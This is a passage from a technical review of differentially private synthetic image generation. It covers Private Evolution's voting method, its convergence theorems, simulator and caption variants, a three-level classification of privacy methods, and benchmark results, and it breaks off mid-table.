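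With 55,000 sensitive images and 1,000 candidates, the average count is 55 votes, or twice the noise. With 10,000 candidates, the noise in each count stays the same, but the average falls to 5.5 votes, a fifth of the noise, because the same votes are spread over more candidates.

In practice the votes are uneven, which helps, and the threshold removes much of the noise. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 candidates have 110 votes each and the other 9,500 have none. With a threshold of 55, about 490 of the candidates with votes remain, along with about 215 of those without. Without the threshold, roughly half of the 9,500 candidates with no votes would have a positive noisy count and could be drawn.

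A data holder who wants 10,000 images can also run the vote on 1,000 candidates and then have the public model generate ten variations of each selected candidate. This uses no additional privacy budget because generating the variations only post-processes the vote's result.

Small collections are harder because a hundred images give only a hundred votes. *PCEvolve* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case by replacing the noisy count with a version of the exponential mechanism, which chooses at random but favours options with better scores. It outperformed Private Evolution on four specialised datasets.

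*Soft Voting for Policy-Aware Private Data Synthesis* (Hu, Babu and Milani, 2026) divides each record's vote among several candidates according to distance. If the whole vote goes to one candidate, a tiny change to a record on the border between two candidates can move all of it. Dividing the vote means that a small change shifts only a small part. This reduces the noise under a weaker privacy definition that protects only selected changes to a record, such as an age changing from 34 to 35. Under ordinary differential privacy, where any record can replace any other, most of this reduction disappears. Hu, Babu and Milani tested the method on tables, to which *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4* (2026) had already extended the noisy vote.

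### Results on photographs

In 2023, Private Evolution reached an FID of 7.87 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.67, using a public diffusion model trained on ImageNet. PDP-Diffusion, the best earlier method, had needed ε = 32 for a similar score.

By the arithmetic above, this run had far too many candidates. There were 50,000 candidates for 50,000 sensitive images, so the average count was one vote, while the noise was about 14 votes and the threshold was 20. About 8% of candidates with no votes therefore pass the threshold by chance. The selection probably still worked because votes in the first rounds are very uneven. Few random ImageNet-style pictures look like a frog, for example, and those few collect most of the frog votes. Candidates that pass by chance are also still natural-looking pictures, which limits the damage to FID.

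The method also had an advantage on FID because its votes selected images using embeddings from the Inception network, which FID also uses to score them. This is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, since the team also obtained good results with CLIP embeddings.

Downstream accuracy does not depend on Inception in this way. With weaker noise, a classifier trained on 50,000 synthetic images reached 72.5% after one round, at ε = 1.36, and 78.8% after two, at ε = 1.99. Three more rounds raised ε to 3.34 but accuracy only to 81.7%. Generating a million variations of the final set and combining five classifiers raised accuracy to 89.1% without further privacy loss.

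Camelyon17, the set of lymph node images, was a harder test. With the same ImageNet model, Private Evolution reached 80.3% accuracy at ε = 10, compared with PDP-Diffusion's 91.1%. Random guessing would give 50%. The synthetic images came to look like tissue, although the public model had been trained on everyday photographs. The team argue that such a model can in principle produce almost any image, and that the votes steer it towards ones it would rarely produce otherwise. They also concede that private training remains the better choice when the sensitive dataset is large and no public model resembles it.

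The team also ran the method with Stable Diffusion on 100 photographs of each of two cats, at 512 × 512 pixels. The photographs had never been posted online, so Stable Diffusion could not have seen them in training. The synthetic cats had the main features of the real ones, but the team showed this with sample pictures rather than a measurement.

### The convergence theorem and its assumptions

The 2023 paper includes a proof that the candidates approach the sensitive images in Wasserstein distance, which is how far the points of one collection must move to turn it into the other.

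The first theorem leaves out the privacy noise. It assumes that all embeddings lie within a region of diameter D, that the public model makes variations by adding Gaussian noise to an embedding at several different scales, and that every candidate with a vote stays in the next round along with its variations. Take a sensitive image x and its nearest candidate z. In d dimensions, most of a random step goes sideways, so a single variation of z rarely gets much closer to x. But with L variations at the right scale, there is at least an even chance that one of them reduces the distance by a factor of

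1 − (log L)/(4d).

If none does, z is still there, so nothing is lost. With N sensitive images, the candidates come within a distance η of all of them, except with probability τ, after a number of rounds T well above

d · log(D/η)/log L + log(N/τ).

The second theorem adds the noise but also makes a much stronger assumption, that every sensitive image occurs B times in the dataset. All B copies vote for the same candidate. If B is well above the threshold, and the threshold is well above the noise, candidates with votes are kept and those without are removed, so the noisy method behaves just like the noiseless one. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, B has to be larger than √(d · log(1/δ))/ε. For an embedding of 2,048 numbers, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, that is about 150 copies of every image.

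In real collections, most images do not occur many times, as the assumption requires. The 2023 team defend the assumption by pointing out that no private method can reproduce a group with too few members, and that similar images will tend to vote for the same candidate while all the candidates are still far away. The second argument is reasonable for the first rounds but less so later, when nearby candidates split the group's votes. The team also acknowledge that if every image did occur many times, a simpler private method could find the sensitive images exactly.

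The theorem also predicts far too many rounds, on the order of d (here 2,048), whereas the experiments needed about 20. The team attributes this gap to realistic images occupying only a small part of the embedding space. To test this explanation, they made 3,000 variations of a CIFAR-10 image and found that far fewer than 2,048 directions accounted for 80% of the differences between the embeddings.

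Gonzalez, Fanti and Ramdas (2025), in *Private Evolution Converges*, removed the assumption of repeated images. They first proved that the old proof cannot do without it. If a method with δ = 0 places a synthetic image within η of every sensitive one, its ε must be at least on the order of d · log(1/η), which is no useful protection in high dimensions. They therefore bounded the average distance instead. They also replaced the threshold, which can wipe out all the votes if they are spread thinly, with a step that finds the valid distribution closest to the noisy counts. For any dataset of N images, the expected Wasserstein distance is then at most about

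d · D · (√(log(1/δ)) / (Nε))^(1/d),

up to logarithmic factors. The distance shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, but extremely slowly, since halving it takes about 2^d times as many images.

The analysis by Gonzalez and colleagues is more useful as a guide to settings. The best number of candidates is intermediate, because adding candidates increases the total noise in the vote, while using fewer represents the data less well. If the random images already resemble the sensitive ones, noisy voting can move them further away, so the best number of rounds may be zero. Simulations with two-dimensional points confirmed both effects.

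### Private Evolution as learning-augmented clustering

None of these bounds takes account of how good the public model is, although the method clearly depends on it. McMillan, Talwar and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering*, put the model into the analysis. A *learning-augmented* algorithm gets help from a trained model, and its guarantee depends on how good that help is. They make two assumptions:

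- The possible images form a set of low dimension k, in the sense that 2^k balls of half the radius are enough to cover any ball in the set.
- The variations of a candidate spread towards the sensitive images. At least a fraction 1/λ of their total variance must lie in the direction of the sensitive image that the candidate is meant to approach, and a variation must have a reasonable chance of moving that way.

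The expected Wasserstein distance, for a region of diameter one, is then at most about

λ^(1 + 1/(2k)) · (√(log(1/δ)) / (εN))^(1/k),

again up to logarithmic factors. The number of coordinates in the embedding no longer appears. McMillan and colleagues also show that a private method without a suitable generator cannot have such a guarantee, even if all the sensitive data lie along a single line. This is the first theoretical account of why the public model matters so much.

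For images, however, the bound is still far too weak to predict the good results. McMillan and colleagues put the effective dimension of variations at about 150 for images and 15 for text. These are not measurements of k itself, but if k were 150, halving the error would take 2^150 times as many images.

The second assumption also shows how the method can get stuck. Suppose the public model can only produce images along a winding path through the embedding space. A candidate may sit at a bend where moving either way along the path first leads away from the sensitive images. All its variations then lose the vote to the candidate, and the method makes no progress, even if the path eventually reaches the sensitive images.

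McMillan and colleagues found a second problem in step 6, which chooses candidates by their counts and ignores where they lie. In their example, the method keeps three candidates per round, and the data form two distant clusters, one with 70% of the data and the other with 30%. Even without noise, there is a 34% chance (0.7³) that all three draws come from the larger cluster. If variations cannot cross between clusters, the method cannot recover the smaller cluster after that. The chance that both clusters still have a candidate after eight rounds is about 2.5%. Choosing the three candidates with the highest counts does not help, because all three can come from the larger cluster.

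Rare groups face the same risk in runs with far more than three candidates. With 1,000 candidates, a group that makes up 0.1% of the data has a 37% chance of losing all its candidates in any one round, even before noise is added. In a medical collection, such a group might be patients with a rare disease.

Their remedy, GAPE, chooses a set of candidates that together lie close to all the votes. It discards low counts, then keeps swapping one chosen candidate for another while this reduces the total distance from the votes to the chosen set. They proved that GAPE finds every cluster if the clusters are far apart and each is large enough and starts with a candidate nearby. The required cluster size grows roughly with the square root of the dataset size, which is about 235 for a dataset of 55,000, ignoring constants and other factors. In experiments, which used only text, GAPE performed about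 as well as existing versions of Private Evolution, and at large ε it covered more of the variety in the data.

### Simulators in place of the public model

The main objection to Private Evolution is that it can only produce images that the public model can already generate. Voting selects among the model's images without changing its weights, so it cannot teach the model new kinds of image as private training can. On MNIST, with a model trained on ImageNet, Private Evolution's images gave a downstream accuracy of 27.9% at ε = 1 and 32.7% at ε = 10, and most of them contained no recognisable digit. A larger privacy budget hardly helps, because the noise is not the main problem.

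Lin, Baltrusaitis and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3*, argued that the images can come from any program that can produce random images and variations of them, including the graphics software that film studios use. They call programs that are not neural networks *simulators* and the method Sim-PE. A simulator draws an image from a list of settings. To make a variation, Sim-PE changes each numerical setting by a small random amount and occasionally redraws a setting with no natural order, such as hairstyle.

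The MNIST experiment used a short program that draws text and has five settings. Its random images had digits of the wrong size, angle and stroke width, and often of the wrong class, so a classifier trained on them had an accuracy of only 11.6%. After voting at ε = 1, accuracy rose to 89.1%. The program was about 80 times faster than the diffusion model and ran without a graphics card.

For faces, Sim-PE had access only to 1.2 million images produced by graphics software, not to the software itself. A direct vote on all of them would fail for the same reason as the vote on 10,000 candidates, since 200,000 sensitive faces would give each candidate an average of one sixth of a vote. Sim-PE therefore starts with a random selection from the pool. To make a variation of a surviving face, it picks one of that face's nearest neighbours in the pool. This avoids voting on regions of the pool where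 the first candidates had no support.

A third simulator drew simple cartoon avatars. The results were:

| Sensitive dataset | Source of candidates | Accuracy, ε = 1 | FID, ε = 1 | Accuracy, ε = 10 | FID, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ImageNet model | 27.9% | 48.8 | 32.7% | 45.3 |
| MNIST | text-printing program | 89.1% | 20.7 | 93.6% | 9.4 |
| Faces (male or female) | ImageNet model | 70.5% | 23.4 | 74.2% | 22.0 |
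| Faces | computer-generated faces | 80.0% | 24.7 | 82.5% | 20.8 |
| Faces | cartoon avatars | 62.6% | 101.4 | 63.2% | 99.5 |
| Faces | avatars first, then ImageNet model | 72.7% | 15.0 | 78.1% | 11.9 |

The computer-generated faces improved accuracy but barely changed FID. They fill more of the picture than real faces do, and choosing from a fixed pool cannot correct that. Avatars alone were barely more accurate than always guessing "female", which would be right 61.4% of the time. But they gave the best FID of any source of faces when used as a starting point for the ImageNet model. That model rarely produces a face by chance, but an avatar already has eyes, a nose and an outline in the right places, so the model only has to make it realistic.

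These results resolve the objection only where a suitable simulator exists. The text-printing program works on MNIST because its user already knows that the sensitive images show digits. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with other methods is not like for like. Somebody would have to write a simulator for a rare type of scan, which may be harder than training a model.

### Voting on captions

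*Synthesize Privacy-Preserving High-Resolution Images via Private Textual Intermediaries* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses votes on generated images to revise a set of captions rather than the images themselves. A language model writes random captions, and a text-to-image model draws a picture for each. Each sensitive image counts as a vote for the caption of the nearest picture. The method adds noise to the vote counts, draws captions according to the noisy counts, and has the language model rewrite them for the next round. The final captions serve as prompts for high-resolution images.

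The sensitivity is unchanged because each image still has one vote. The advantage is that a caption is much shorter than a large picture, and the text-to-image model supplies the fine detail. Rewriting a caption can also change a picture's whole composition, which varying the picture itself seldom does.

The published pipeline also begins by captioning every sensitive image, in some experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The algorithm never uses these captions when the votes come from images, so a data holder can then skip this step. Keeping it would be unwise if the captioning model runs on another company's servers, because the data holder would be sending the sensitive images there unprotected.

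Wang and colleagues compared this method with ordinary Private Evolution, and with a version in which captions of the sensitive images vote directly on the candidate captions. FID at ε = 1 was:

| Sensitive dataset | Private Evolution on images | Captions, images vote | Captions, captions vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | 40.4 | 26.7 | 40.7 |
| European art | 76.5 | 50.8 | 62.5 |
| Screenshots | 50.5 | 36.5 | 121.9 |
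| Cats | 64.6 | 119.7 | 116.6 |

Most of the gain disappears when the votes are based on captions, and on screenshots the results are far worse than with Private Evolution. A caption can describe a sensitive image correctly and still lead the text-to-image model to generate something quite different, a mismatch that voting on the generated images can detect.

On high-resolution faces at ε = 1, voting on captions reached an FID of 33.3, compared with 57.0 for a latent diffusion model fine-tuned with DP-SGD. Part of that difference comes from the newer text-to-image model used with voting. When both methods used the same latent model, voting scored 38.0 and fine-tuning 57.0 at ε = 1, and 16.8 and 50.1 at ε = 10.

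The cats are the exception, probably because the dataset consists of photographs of particular cats. Words can describe a tabby on a sofa but not one animal's exact markings, which a variation of a picture can preserve. Noise does not explain the exception, because raising ε to 10 improved the score only from 119.7 to 113.9.

Captions therefore help more with large and varied images than with unfamiliar subjects, because the text-to-image model must still be able to generate what the caption describes. Wang and colleagues say it may fail on specialised medical images and satellite data.

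## How the methods were sorted into three levels, and what each level protects

Researchers at first added noise wherever a particular generator allowed it, and classified the methods later. In 2023, Chen and colleagues grouped them by which parts of the pipeline an attacker may see. In 2025, Gong and colleagues introduced the input, model and output levels. The guide by Ponomareva and colleagues, published in a journal in July 2026, mainly separates methods that train a model on the sensitive images from methods that do not. The schemes group most methods the same way, but differ on those that add noise to something that fits two descriptions.

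### Four positions for the privacy barrier

Chen and colleagues describe the training of a generator as a loop. The generator produces synthetic images, a *measurement* compares them with real ones, and the result goes back to the generator as an update. In a GAN, the discriminator does the measuring; in DP-MERF, a fixed formula does. The privacy barrier can cut this loop at four points:

- *Between the real data and the measurement.* The trainer adds noise to a summary of the real images and compares generated images only with that summary, as in DP-MERF, PEARL, DP-HP, DP-NTK and DP-SWD.
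- *Within the measurement.* The trainer protects the discriminator itself, with noisy gradients in DP-GAN and noisy votes in PATE-GAN.
- *Between the measurement and the synthetic images.* The measurement uses real images without protection, and the noise goes into the signal it returns to the generator, as in GS-WGAN, G-PATE, DataLens and DP-Sinkhorn.
- *Within the generator.* The noise goes into the gradients of the generator's own weights, as in the diffusion models.

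With a GAN, the trainer can choose among these positions for the privacy barrier. A diffusion model takes real images as input and its loss is also computed from them, so the barrier usually has to be inside the generator's own update.

A barrier close to the data also protects everything that comes after it. In DP-MERF, for example, the privacy guarantee covers the noisy summary and therefore also the training loss, the gradients and the finished generator. The generator is the last possible position for the barrier, because nothing smaller can produce images.

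### From four positions to three levels

Gong and colleagues' input level corresponds to a barrier between data and measurement, and their model level covers the other three positions. Their output level has no counterpart because Private Evolution does not train a generator. The table below shows how they sort the twelve methods in their benchmark. The last column gives each method's barrier position, based on Chen and colleagues' definitions where they did not discuss the method.

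| Method | Level | What the noise is added to | Position of the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-MERF | input | average of random-wave features | between data and measurement |
| DP-NTK | input | average of features from an untrained network | between data and measurement |
| DP-Kernel | model | training loss | unclear |
| DP-GAN | model | gradients of the discriminator's weights | within the measurement |
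| GS-WGAN | model | gradients at the generated images | between measurement and synthetic images |
| DPDM | model | gradients of the generator's weights | within the generator |
| PDP-Diffusion | model | gradients of the generator's weights | within the generator |
| DP-LDM | model | gradients of the generator's weights | within the generator |
| DP-LoRA | model | gradients of the generator's weights | within the generator |
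| PrivImage | model | gradients of the generator's weights | within the generator |
| DP-FETA | mixed | averaged images, then gradients of the generator's weights | between data and measurement, and within the generator |
| Private Evolution | output | vote counts | none of the four |

DP-FETA, a method from 2025, trains a diffusion model on noisy averages of the sensitive images before it turns to the images themselves.

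The twelve methods are divided unevenly among the levels. Eight belong to the model level, ranging from GANs trained from scratch to diffusion models pretrained on a million photographs. The output level contains only Private Evolution, so a benchmark result for that level is a result for one method.

If Private Evolution had to take one of the four positions, it would fit best between measurement and synthetic images. It compares real images with generated ones in a vote, and it adds noise to the outcome before the outcome affects any image. But Private Evolution makes this comparison with a public network, whereas GS-WGAN's discriminator has learned from the sensitive images and must stay secret.

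The term "input level" also has an older and wider meaning. Ponomareva and colleagues use it for any approach that makes the data private before model training. The alternatives are to train the model with DP-SGD or to add noise only to its predictions. In this sense, all private synthetic data are input-level for someone who trains a model on them, such as a researcher who downloads synthetic X-rays to train a classifier. Images from DPDM are therefore input-level for their users, although they are model-level for the person who makes them.

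### Methods that train and methods that do not

Ponomareva and colleagues divide methods into those that train a model with noise on the sensitive data and those that only call a finished model. In practice, this determines whether the data holder needs access to a model's weights and the hardware for private training. For images, they list five families: training or fine-tuning with DP-SGD, voting through an API, PATE-style GANs, methods that use captions as an intermediate step, and releasing noisy statistics. They put DP-MERF in the last family, which they describe as not particularly successful.

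DP-SGD training falls under the model level, and voting falls under the output level. The feature methods fit neither of the two main groups well, because they train a generator, but only on a noisy summary. The guide also says that PATE-style GANs "sit in an awkward place", because they train models but add noise to votes or aggregated gradients.

Methods that use captions can belong to the output level or the model level. When sensitive images are used to vote on pictures generated from captions, the noise is added at the output level. Kong and Syed (2025), whose work the guide describes, instead used DP-SGD to fine-tune two language models, one that writes descriptions of photo albums and another that writes descriptions of the photos in each album. An image generator then turns these descriptions into pictures. This method adds noise while training the language models and leaves the image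 generator unchanged.

The guide lists one method, DP-DRE, both as a release of noisy statistics and as a GAN trained with DP-SGD, and both descriptions are accurate. DP-DRE encodes images with a public network and uses DP-SGD to train a small GAN that estimates how the sensitive features differ from public ones. It then samples features using this estimate and decodes them into images.

### What may be released

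All three levels give the released images the same formal protection for the same ε, δ and definition of neighbouring datasets. For example, images from DP-MERF and DPDM at ε = 1 have the same formal guarantee if both methods also use the same δ and definition of neighbouring datasets.

In practice the definitions differ. DP-MERF, DP-NTK and DP-Kernel use replace-one, while most of the other methods in the benchmark use add-or-remove-one. Gong and colleagues show that this hardly matters for an average of feature vectors of length one. Suppose one dataset has m − 1 images and the other has the same images plus one more. The extra image contributes at most 1/m to the new average. It also changes the divisor from m − 1 to m, which shifts the contribution of each old image slightly. Together the change is at most

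(m − 1) · 1/(m(m − 1)) + 1/m = 2/m,

the same bound as for a replacement. One amount of noise therefore serves both definitions. With DP-SGD the definition does matter, because replace-one doubles the sensitivity.

The levels do differ in what else the data holder may release besides the images:

| Where the noise goes in | May be released | Must stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Input: summary of features | the noisy summary and everything computed from it, including the generator | the exact summary |
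| Model: training of the discriminator | the discriminator (in PATE-GAN only the student), its noisy gradients and the generator | exact gradients; in PATE-GAN, the teachers and their exact votes |
| Model: signal to the generator | the noisy signals and the generator | the discriminator |
| Model: training of the generator | the noisy gradients and every saved version of the generator | exact gradients |
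| Output: votes | the noisy counts and the candidates of every round | exact counts and individual votes |

If a hospital publishes a noisy summary, others can train better generators on it years later without further privacy loss. If it publishes a generator, users can draw as many images as they like, but with GS-WGAN it must not publish the discriminator as well. With Private Evolution, the hospital could publish a full record of the noisy votes so that others can check how it selected the images.

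Releasing only the synthetic images is safer in practice than releasing the generator that made them. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that the images alone give an attacker less to work with, because nobody can query a generator that the data holder has deleted or kept private. The formal bound is no tighter when only the images are released, since it already holds for an attacker who has the generator.

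Some leaks can happen at any level. The noise must stay secret at every level, because anyone who knows it can subtract it. Chen and colleagues also warn about small statistics that developers forget to protect, such as the mean and standard deviation of the sensitive pixels, which many programs use to rescale images before training. The share of each class is another example. If such numbers come from the sensitive images and influence the result, they need their own noise and part of the privacy budget.

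A stated ε is also easier to get right at some levels than at others. DP-MERF computes one average and adds noise once, while DP-SGD depends on assumptions about thousands of training steps. The usual accounting for DP-SGD assumes each image enters each batch independently at random, but most programs shuffle the images and work through them in batches of fixed size. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, the true ε can then be up to four times the calculated one. They also warn against batch normalisation, a common network layer that rescales each image's values using the whole batch. It lets one image affect the gradients of the others, so clipping each gradient no longer limits that image's influence. Feature averages and votes avoid both problems when they use every sensitive image in each release and treat each image separately.

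### Cases on the boundary

Gong and colleagues classify DP-Kernel as a model-level method that adds noise to the training loss. In their appendix on neighbouring datasets, they say it makes a mean embedding private, as DP-MERF and DP-NTK do. These descriptions are compatible because the sensitive images enter the loss through an average similarity, which is a mean embedding in the form of a function instead of a list of numbers.

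DP-Kernel's level depends on how the trainer draws the noise. If the trainer draws one random noise function for the whole run, there is a single noisy release and the training is post-processing, as at the input level. If it draws fresh noise at every step, each step is a new release and the privacy losses add up, as in DP-SGD. DP-Kernel adds noise during training and sums the privacy losses, so the model level is a defensible choice, even though the noisy quantity is typical of the input level.

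The case for labeling PrivImage differently is stronger. Its noisy count of public labels fits the benchmark's description of input-level methods, which extract high-level characteristics from the sensitive images and add noise to those characteristics. PrivImage then adds noise again through DP-SGD. DP-FETA also releases a noisy summary before DP-SGD, and the benchmark classifies it as mixed.

By the definition of the mixed level, PrivImage belongs there. DP-FETA trains on its noisy averages, while PrivImage only uses its noisy counts to select other images, but the levels are supposed to show where the noise is added, not how a method uses the noisy result. When Gong and colleagues combine either step with other methods, they count the additional privacy loss from that step.

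Private Evolution's votes are also a statistic of the sensitive data. Each sensitive image corresponds to a feature vector with one entry per candidate, set to 1 for the nearest candidate and 0 for the others. Each vector has norm 1, and the vote counts are the sum of these vectors. Each round is therefore mathematically the same kind of release as DP-MERF's, but with different features.

DP-MERF and Private Evolution differ mainly in when they choose the features. DP-MERF fixes them before generating anything, while Private Evolution bases them on the current candidates, so each round can test differences that the previous round could not have tested.

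### Location, dimension or number of releases

If votes and feature averages are so similar, the location of the noise may not explain why methods behave differently. Gong and colleagues suggest that the dimension of the quantity that receives the noise explains it. They find that methods that add noise to low-dimensional quantities, such as DP-MERF's features or DP-Kernel's loss, depend less on the privacy budget than methods that add noise to the gradients of millions of weights.

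The number of noisy releases matters as well. Let Δ be the sensitivity, d the number of values in each release and T the number of releases. If σ is the noise multiplier that a single release would need for the chosen budget, and every release uses all the data, the noise in each of the T releases has a length of about

σΔ · √(dT).

Four times as many releases therefore lengthen the noise in each one as much as four times as many values would. The benchmark's settings for MNIST show how far the methods differ:

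| Method | Level | Values in each release | Noisy releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-MERF | input | 100,000 | 1 |
| GS-WGAN | model | 784 | 64,000 |
| DPDM | model | 3.8 million | 2,196 |
| Private Evolution | output | one per candidate | 8 |

(DP-MERF trains for 3,000 steps, but none of them uses the sensitive images again. GS-WGAN trains for 2,000 steps, with 32 noisy gradients in each.)

GS-WGAN adds noise to only 784 values at a time, but by the formula its full run is equivalent to a single release of about 50 million values. Choosing randomly among its 1,000 discriminators reduces the privacy loss, but low dimension alone does not keep the amount of noise small. GS-WGAN and DPDM also add noise at the same level but differ in both columns, so the level is a poor guide to the amount of noise.

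Even together, dimension and the number of releases do not predict image quality. By this measure DPDM needs far more noise than the others, yet it produces some of the best digits in the benchmark, partly because much of its noise cancels out over the run. DP-NTK is a second exception, and its results show that one method at one level can be either robust or fragile. In Yang and colleagues' tests on MNIST, its accuracy fell by only about two points between ε = 10 and ε = 1, despite its very large number of features. In the benchmark, which used other settings, it fell from 91.3% to 50.0%.

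Where the noise is added determines what the data holder may release. It is linked to the amount of noise only because summaries are usually smaller than networks and need fewer releases. The achievable image quality also depends on what the features capture and what the generator has already learned, which the three levels don't cover.

### One image is not one person

All twelve methods in the benchmark protect single images. That is enough if each person contributes one image and appears in no other, but this is often not true. In the Camelyon collection, for example, the 337,340 small tissue images are pieces of much larger microscope scans, so one patient can account for many of them.

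The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of images per person grows. By the general rule for groups, a procedure that satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy for one image protects a group of k images with

(kε, k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ).

For a patient with ten scans and a stated budget of (1, 0.00001), this gives ε = 10 and δ of about 0.81, which is a worthless guarantee. The Gaussian mechanism gives a somewhat better one. Removing ten scans changes a sum by at most ten times as much as removing one, which is equivalent to dividing the noise multiplier by ten. For a single release with the smallest σ that achieves ε = 1, the patient's ε is about 14, with δ still at 0.00001. These are worst cases, in which all ten scans push the result in the same direction, but scans of one patient tend to be alike.

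Ponomareva and colleagues call ε up to 1 strong and ε up to 10 reasonable, assuming that the protected unit is a person or that each person contributes at most one image. Many papers report such values with a single image as the protected unit, and these ratings do not carry over to that case.

A data holder can protect people instead of images at any level, but has to change the method:

- With DP-SGD, the trainer can compute one gradient from all of a person's images and clip that. This requires changes to how the program forms its batches. A simpler option is to keep only a few images per person and adjust the accounting.
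- In Private Evolution, the data holder can scale down a person's votes so that together they form a vector of length at most one.
- For a feature average, the data holder can first average each person's feature vectors and then average over people. By the same argument as before, the sensitivity is 2 divided by the number of people.

In each case the noise now has to hide a person rather than an image, and there are fewer people than images. The problem becomes extreme if several hospitals each want all their patients protected as one group, because the unit is then a hospital and private training usually needs tens of thousands of units.

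It is also hard to tell which images concern which people. Ponomareva and colleagues note that a photo of someone's kitchen can reveal private information even with every face blurred. A person may also appear in pictures that others took. To find all the images that concern each person, the data holder might have to run facial recognition on the collection, which raises further privacy problems. And if the same secret appears in many people's images, protecting each person separately gives that secret weaker protection than the stated ε.

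Grouping by person also affects the evaluation. The benchmark chooses a classifier with added noise, using images held out from the synthesiser. Because the two sets of images do not overlap, the total ε is the larger of the two budgets, not their sum. But if a patient has scans in both sets, the budgets add up for that patient.

### What "public" pretraining data leave unprotected

No level protects the people in the pretraining images. Two neighbouring datasets differ only in a sensitive image, and the public images are the same in both. A generator could therefore reproduce a pretraining photograph exactly without violating its privacy guarantee. This risk is realistic, since researchers have extracted near-copies of such images from Stable Diffusion.

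Gong and colleagues define public datasets as ones that can be released without privacy concerns. An image that anyone can download may not qualify, because the person in it may never have agreed to its use or may not know it is online. They reject LAION, a vast collection of captioned web images, for this reason and because of copyright, but their appendix lists it among the public datasets. They also name Stable Diffusion as a model that Private Evolution can use, although its training images came from the web too.

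How much a method relies on public images has little to do with its level. Gong and colleagues classify this reliance separately, in three groups: Private Evolution uses a finished public model, PDP-Diffusion and DP-LDM pretrain on a whole public dataset, and PrivImage pretrains on a selected part of one. DPDM and DP-MERF are at different levels, but neither uses public images.

Selection may even increase the risk for the people in the selected pictures. The benchmark pretrains PrivImage for as many steps as PDP-Diffusion but on only 5% of the images, so the model trains on each of them about 3,200 times instead of 160. Generators memorise repeated images more readily, although the benchmark did not test for this here. A hospital would ideally pretrain on images whose subjects agreed to that use, but these may be few or unlike its own scans.

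### The cost of trying out settings

Developers usually run a method many times with different settings and report the best result. If they use sensitive images to judge the runs, the choice itself reveals something about those images. Adding up the privacy budgets gives an upper limit on the privacy loss, so twenty trial runs at ε = 1 have a total ε of at most 20. A more careful analysis may lower this limit, but not to zero.

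Gong and colleagues say that current image-synthesis methods do not account for this cost, and that their own benchmark doesn't either. To limit the problem, they kept the default settings from each method's published code. This avoids much new tuning, but the original developers probably chose many of those defaults by testing on the same standard datasets.

Tuning causes more privacy loss at some levels than at others. After a feature method has released its noisy summary, the developer can try any number of generators and learning rates, and compare the results by how well they match the summary, without further privacy loss. With DP-SGD, trying a new learning rate or clipping bound requires a new private training run. Private Evolution has fewer settings, but changing the embedding network or number of candidates requires new votes. Even for feature methods, choosing the features by their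 results on sensitive images causes privacy loss.

### Noise that each person adds

At all three levels, a trusted data holder sees the real images and adds the noise. In *local* differential privacy, people do not trust the data holder and add noise to their own data before sending it. Chen and colleagues treat this as a fundamentally different setting because it protects against a different attacker. Input-level methods also add noise early, but they still rely on a trusted data holder. In DP-MERF, for example, the hospital computes the exact average before adding noise, so the method does not protect patients from the hospital.

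Local privacy needs much more noise than privacy with a trusted data holder. In the earlier example, a data holder averaged 10,000 vectors of length at most one, and the noise in each coordinate of the average had a standard deviation of about 0.0019. If each person instead adds noise to their own vector, the noise must hide a change of up to 2, which requires a standard deviation of about 19 per coordinate. Averaging over 10,000 people reduces this to 0.19, a hundred times the noise with a trusted data holder. Local privacy needs about n² people to match the accuracy that a trusted data holder gets with n. Ponomareva and colleagues conclude that protecting all of a person's data in this way on their own device is not currently practical.

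A more workable compromise is for each hospital to add noise before it shares anything, as in the version of GS-WGAN for data held by many parties. Ponomareva and colleagues classify it as local privacy because no central server sees unprotected data. Patients must still trust their own hospital.

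## The three levels measured side by side

Most of the scores so far come from separate papers that used different networks, classifiers and values of δ. Gong and colleagues ran all twelve methods in one framework for DPImageBench, using seven sensitive datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes), EuroSAT (satellite images of ten kinds of land), CelebA faces labelled male or female, and Camelyon tissue with or without tumour cells. Each method produced 60,000 labelled images per dataset at ε = 1 and again at ε = 10. The team also tried budgets from 0.2 to 20 on FashionMNIST.

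Larger images were shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, and the synthesisers had about 3.8 million weights each. All the GAN-based methods share one generator design except GS-WGAN, which performed poorly with it. The diffusion methods share another design, adapted for compressed images where a method needs it. Private Evolution fits this scheme least well because its public model has about 270 million weights.

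### Choosing the classifier

A classifier's accuracy on real images rises and falls during training, so its reported score depends on which saved version is used. According to Gong and colleagues, the published code for five of the twelve methods, including Private Evolution, DP-LoRA and PrivImage, uses the version that does best on the sensitive test images. This inflates the score and is not private. The code for DP-MERF, DP-NTK and DP-Kernel stops training after a fixed number of rounds, which is private but may be too early or too late.

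The benchmark sets aside real images (5,000 for CIFAR-10) that neither the synthesiser nor the final test uses. The program counts how many of these images each saved version of the classifier labels correctly, adds Laplace noise with scale 1/ε to each count, and keeps the version with the highest noisy count. At ε = 1, the noise typically changes a count by one or two images out of 5,000, so it hardly affects the choice.

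The inflation averaged little more than one point for either budget. Choosing the classifier with synthetic images lowered the scores by 3 to 4.5 points on average, but some methods lost far more. DP-Kernel's accuracy on EuroSAT at ε = 1 fell from 48.2% to 27.0%, and DP-LoRA's on MNIST fell from 76.6% to 25.8%. These drops matter to an outside researcher who has only synthetic images for choosing a classifier. The benchmark's main figures, which use noisy validation, show what the data holder could achieve.

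Some scores rose under noisy validation. DP-LoRA's score on MNIST at ε = 1, for example, went from 76.6% to 82.2%. A noisy choice cannot beat the best version of the same classifier, so the two figures must come from different training runs, and the difference shows how much scores vary by chance. A gap of a few points between two methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### Accuracy and FID by level

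The table gives downstream accuracy with noisy validation. The averages are over all seven datasets, and the last three columns are for ε = 10.

| Method | Level | Public images | Average, ε = 1 | Average, ε = 10 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 FID | EuroSAT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-MERF | input | no | 49.9% | 49.2% | 29.0% | 214.1 | 28.0% |
| DP-NTK | input | no | 38.6% | 51.0% | 28.2% | 346.9 | 30.8% |
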